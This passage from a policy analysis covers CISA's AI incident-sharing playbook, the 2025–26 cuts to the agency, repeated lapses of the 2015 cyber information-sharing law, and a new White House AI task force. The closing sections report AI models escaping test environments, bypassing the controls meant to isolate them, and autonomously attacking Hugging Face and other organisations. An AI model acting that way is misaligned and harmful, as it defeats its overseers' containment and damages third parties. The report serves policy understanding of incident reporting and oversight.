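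The list of contributors also shows that the June exercise was only one source for the playbook. It includes Anthropic, Google and several banks, none of which CISA named as a participant in Reston. Palantir was a named participant in June but is not on the list. CISA gives no reason, and the absence may mean nothing, since attending an exercise doesn't entail commenting on a draft. Companies that sell AI security remained well represented. One of them, Robust Intelligence, had meanwhile become part of Cisco, and its technology chief, Hyrum Anderson, was among the colleagues Santos thanked for their work on the playbook.

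### Does it answer Lucas?

CISA's handling rules partly address Lucas's objection. A company worried about embarrassment can ask CISA not to name it, and one worried about competitors can restrict who sees the report. Both options make sharing less risky, and Lucas suspected that risk was the real obstacle.

They work less well in a small industry. A report that names the model, its version, its developer and the product built on it may identify the company to any specialist who reads it. Removing those details protects the sender but makes an AI report much less useful. Lucas had asked for rules on removing such details, but the checklist leaves the sender and CISA to decide how much to remove.

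The Traffic Light Protocol's labels also do not capture the differences he described, such as those between a customer and a competitor or between the Justice Department and the Defense Department. A sender that cares about those differences has to write its own restrictions and rely on every recipient to follow them. The nine headings are the same for a cloud company, a chatbot developer and a bank, although Lucas wanted to begin with what each of them needs.

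The playbook does least to address his point about benefits. A company that reports an attack may get help from CISA, but much of the value goes to other firms, which learn what to look for. A JCDC partner that doesn't report its own incidents can still receive many of the warnings drawn from other companies' incidents.

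## What happened to the arrangements in 2025 and 2026

CISA published the playbook on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump returned to office. Under the playbook, companies would send reports to CISA, CISA staff would turn the reports into warnings, and the 2015 information-sharing act would protect at least some of what the companies disclosed. Over the next two years, CISA lost about a third of its staff, the act lapsed twice, and the White House gave new groups some of the work CISA had planned to do.

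On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The same week, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its advisory boards, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The boards included the AI safety board launched the previous spring and the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks. Later in 2025 the department also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let officials and infrastructure companies discuss sensitive matters in private. Reports under the playbook did not go through any of these bodies, but companies lost places to talk to officials outside an emergency.

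### Fewer people at CISA

By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The White House had also proposed cutting another $700 million from the agency's budget. CISA had gone without a Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and an acting director, Nick Andersen, was still running it in November.

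These figures are for the whole agency. CISA does not appear to have published separate figures for JCDC or said what happened to JCDC.AI.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. He said CISA had been sending fewer alerts and blamed lower "staffing and dollars", according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If he is right, this is indirect evidence that JCDC partners are getting less from the arrangement than they did when the playbook came out.

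Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that Daniel also thought CISA lacked "the bench strength" to help policymakers understand how threats were changing. In the same month, May 2026, former director Jen Easterly called for CISA to be given the power to work with AI developers and infrastructure operators on urgent security flaws. Daniel and Easterly both served Democratic presidents and might be expected to criticise the cuts, but losing this many staff would weaken any agency that has to read and check reports by hand.

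### A law that kept expiring

The 2015 act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not agreed on a renewal. Congress has since extended the act three times, each time in a funding bill and for less than a year.

| Period | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force, under the bill that reopened the government |
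| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, under the Consolidated Appropriations Act |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force, under Public Law 119-103, approved on 2 September |

The dates of the two gaps come from CISA's guidance, as cited in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* gives the terms of the first renewal, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives the terms of the latest one.

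Companies could still share information during the gaps, but without the act's protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and disclosure. Just before the first gap, CISA said it would keep its automated system for exchanging threat indicators running, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025). The loss of protection probably mattered less for that system, which mainly passes on indicators from government agencies, than for a written account of how a company's own AI system had failed.

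The February renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies that shared information during the gaps may therefore have been protected. But a company that discovered an attack in October 2025 had to decide whether to report it without knowing that the law would be renewed retroactively.

Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. But he leads a group whose members already share, and he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting. This could be the more serious effect for AI, because CISA had held its exercises partly to bring in companies it had not worked with before.

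Even when in force, the act fits AI incidents imperfectly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the act does not specifically address AI, and some observers want Congress to widen its definitions. Daniel believed the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies the abilities of a rival's model by training another model on its answers. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said that uncertainty over liability was a key reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools.

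Renewal has support from both parties and from the White House. Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026) reported that national cyber director Sean Cairncross signalled in May 2026 that the administration wanted a long-term extension. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long-term renewal to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He is also angry about CISA's past efforts to influence what those companies removed. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials.

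In November 2026, about three dozen business groups asked Congress to renew the act for ten years before it expired, as Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. They hoped Congress would do this through the annual defence bill. The House had passed a version of the bill in July that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate's version had failed a procedural vote that month. In early December the act was still in force and due to expire on the 11th.

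A separate law from 2022 will require certain infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransomware payments to the government. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the rule that would put the law into effect, and the White House has been reviewing the rule since 1 October 2026. CISA still depends largely on companies to report voluntarily.

### The AI Action Plan and a new sharing group

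In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which kept the idea of sharing information about attacks on AI but proposed a new body for it, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Most such centres serve one industry, as WaterISAC does for water utilities. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would be the first to deal with a technology instead, and that there was no timeline for creating it. It is unclear whether it ever opened.

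The centre would share intelligence about AI security threats across the infrastructure sectors. JCDC.AI was meant to bring together much the same companies, so the proposal could have strengthened CISA's work or duplicated it. A lot would depend on who ran the centre and who could see the information its members sent.

The plan also asked the government to add AI to its incident-response playbooks, which tell federal agencies how to handle attacks on their own systems and are separate from the JCDC playbook. CISA does not appear to have published a revised version, though the voluntary practices for AI agents that it issued with NIST and the NSA in October 2026 cover some of the same topics.

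A year after the plan, the White House announced a group that would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together, as Trump had ordered in June. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes the group's task as sharing information about vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems identify and coordinating the response. The emphasis had shifted since the Reston exercise, where the companies had asked how to respond to an attack on an AI system. The new group was mainly concerned with attacks that AI systems might help someone carry out.

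### The task force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", using his preferred name for AI. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. Trump said it would coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI firms and civil society groups. Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen".

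The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until mid-February 2027 to finish its work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, said it had set up three subcommittees. EconoTimes lists them as coordination with infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement. The first two cover much of what CISA had tried to settle through the exercises and the playbook.

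By early November CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts warned that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On the day that article appeared, Andersen sent CISA's senior staff a memo that listed leading national cyber defence among the agency's top priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*).

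When the task force met on 12 November, members discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to an administration spokesperson's statement reported in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and a vice chair of the task force, spoke about progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share security information. The statement described options under discussion but no new rule or legal protection.

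A company's lawyers may view this group differently from how they view CISA, because the FTC can take companies to court over how they protect customers' data, while CISA has mostly had to rely on goodwill. The 2015 act limits how regulators can use information that companies share under it, so if it lapsed again, companies could become more cautious just as the task force is asking them to be open.

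CISA may still have a part in the task force's work, despite its absence from public discussion. It also kept other duties in AI security. According to the Brennan Center, Trump's June order made CISA, the Treasury and the NSA jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. In October, CISA helped lead work on security guidance for developers of the most advanced AI systems, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

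### The playbook since publication

CISA does not appear to have published the promised updates to the playbook, held a third exercise in the series, or recorded any use of the playbook in a real incident.

Some real incidents gave AI companies a chance to share information early. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment autonomously attacked Hugging Face. Reuters reported that OpenAI and other developers later disclosed further escapes, often weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

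OpenAI had taken part in the Reston exercise, and CISA advised its partners to share information "early and often". The companies may have told the government before they told the public, so they did not necessarily ignore this advice. Still, the late public disclosure suggests that companies hesitate most when the embarrassing facts are about their own systems. The company in CISA's 2024 scenario was the victim of an outside attacker, which made the incident easier to disclose.

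### Attackers that need less help

People carried out every step of the attack in CISA's scenario. By November 2026, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) listed AI agents that complete several stages of an attack with minimal human input among the emerging trends. It also described a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to run a widespread attack in February 2026.

In the Hugging Face case, the company said an autonomous AI agent had reached the systems behind its live service and accessed a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI said its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them during a security evaluation, and had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

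Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that summer that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites. According to Johnson, many researchers at the leading AI companies thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. They were speculating, but their inability to rule this out suggests that monitoring was weak.

Even a fraction of that number would strain the playbook's process, in which a smaller CISA has to sort and check each report. The players in Reston had 64 fictional days to find the cause of one attack and explain it to the government.
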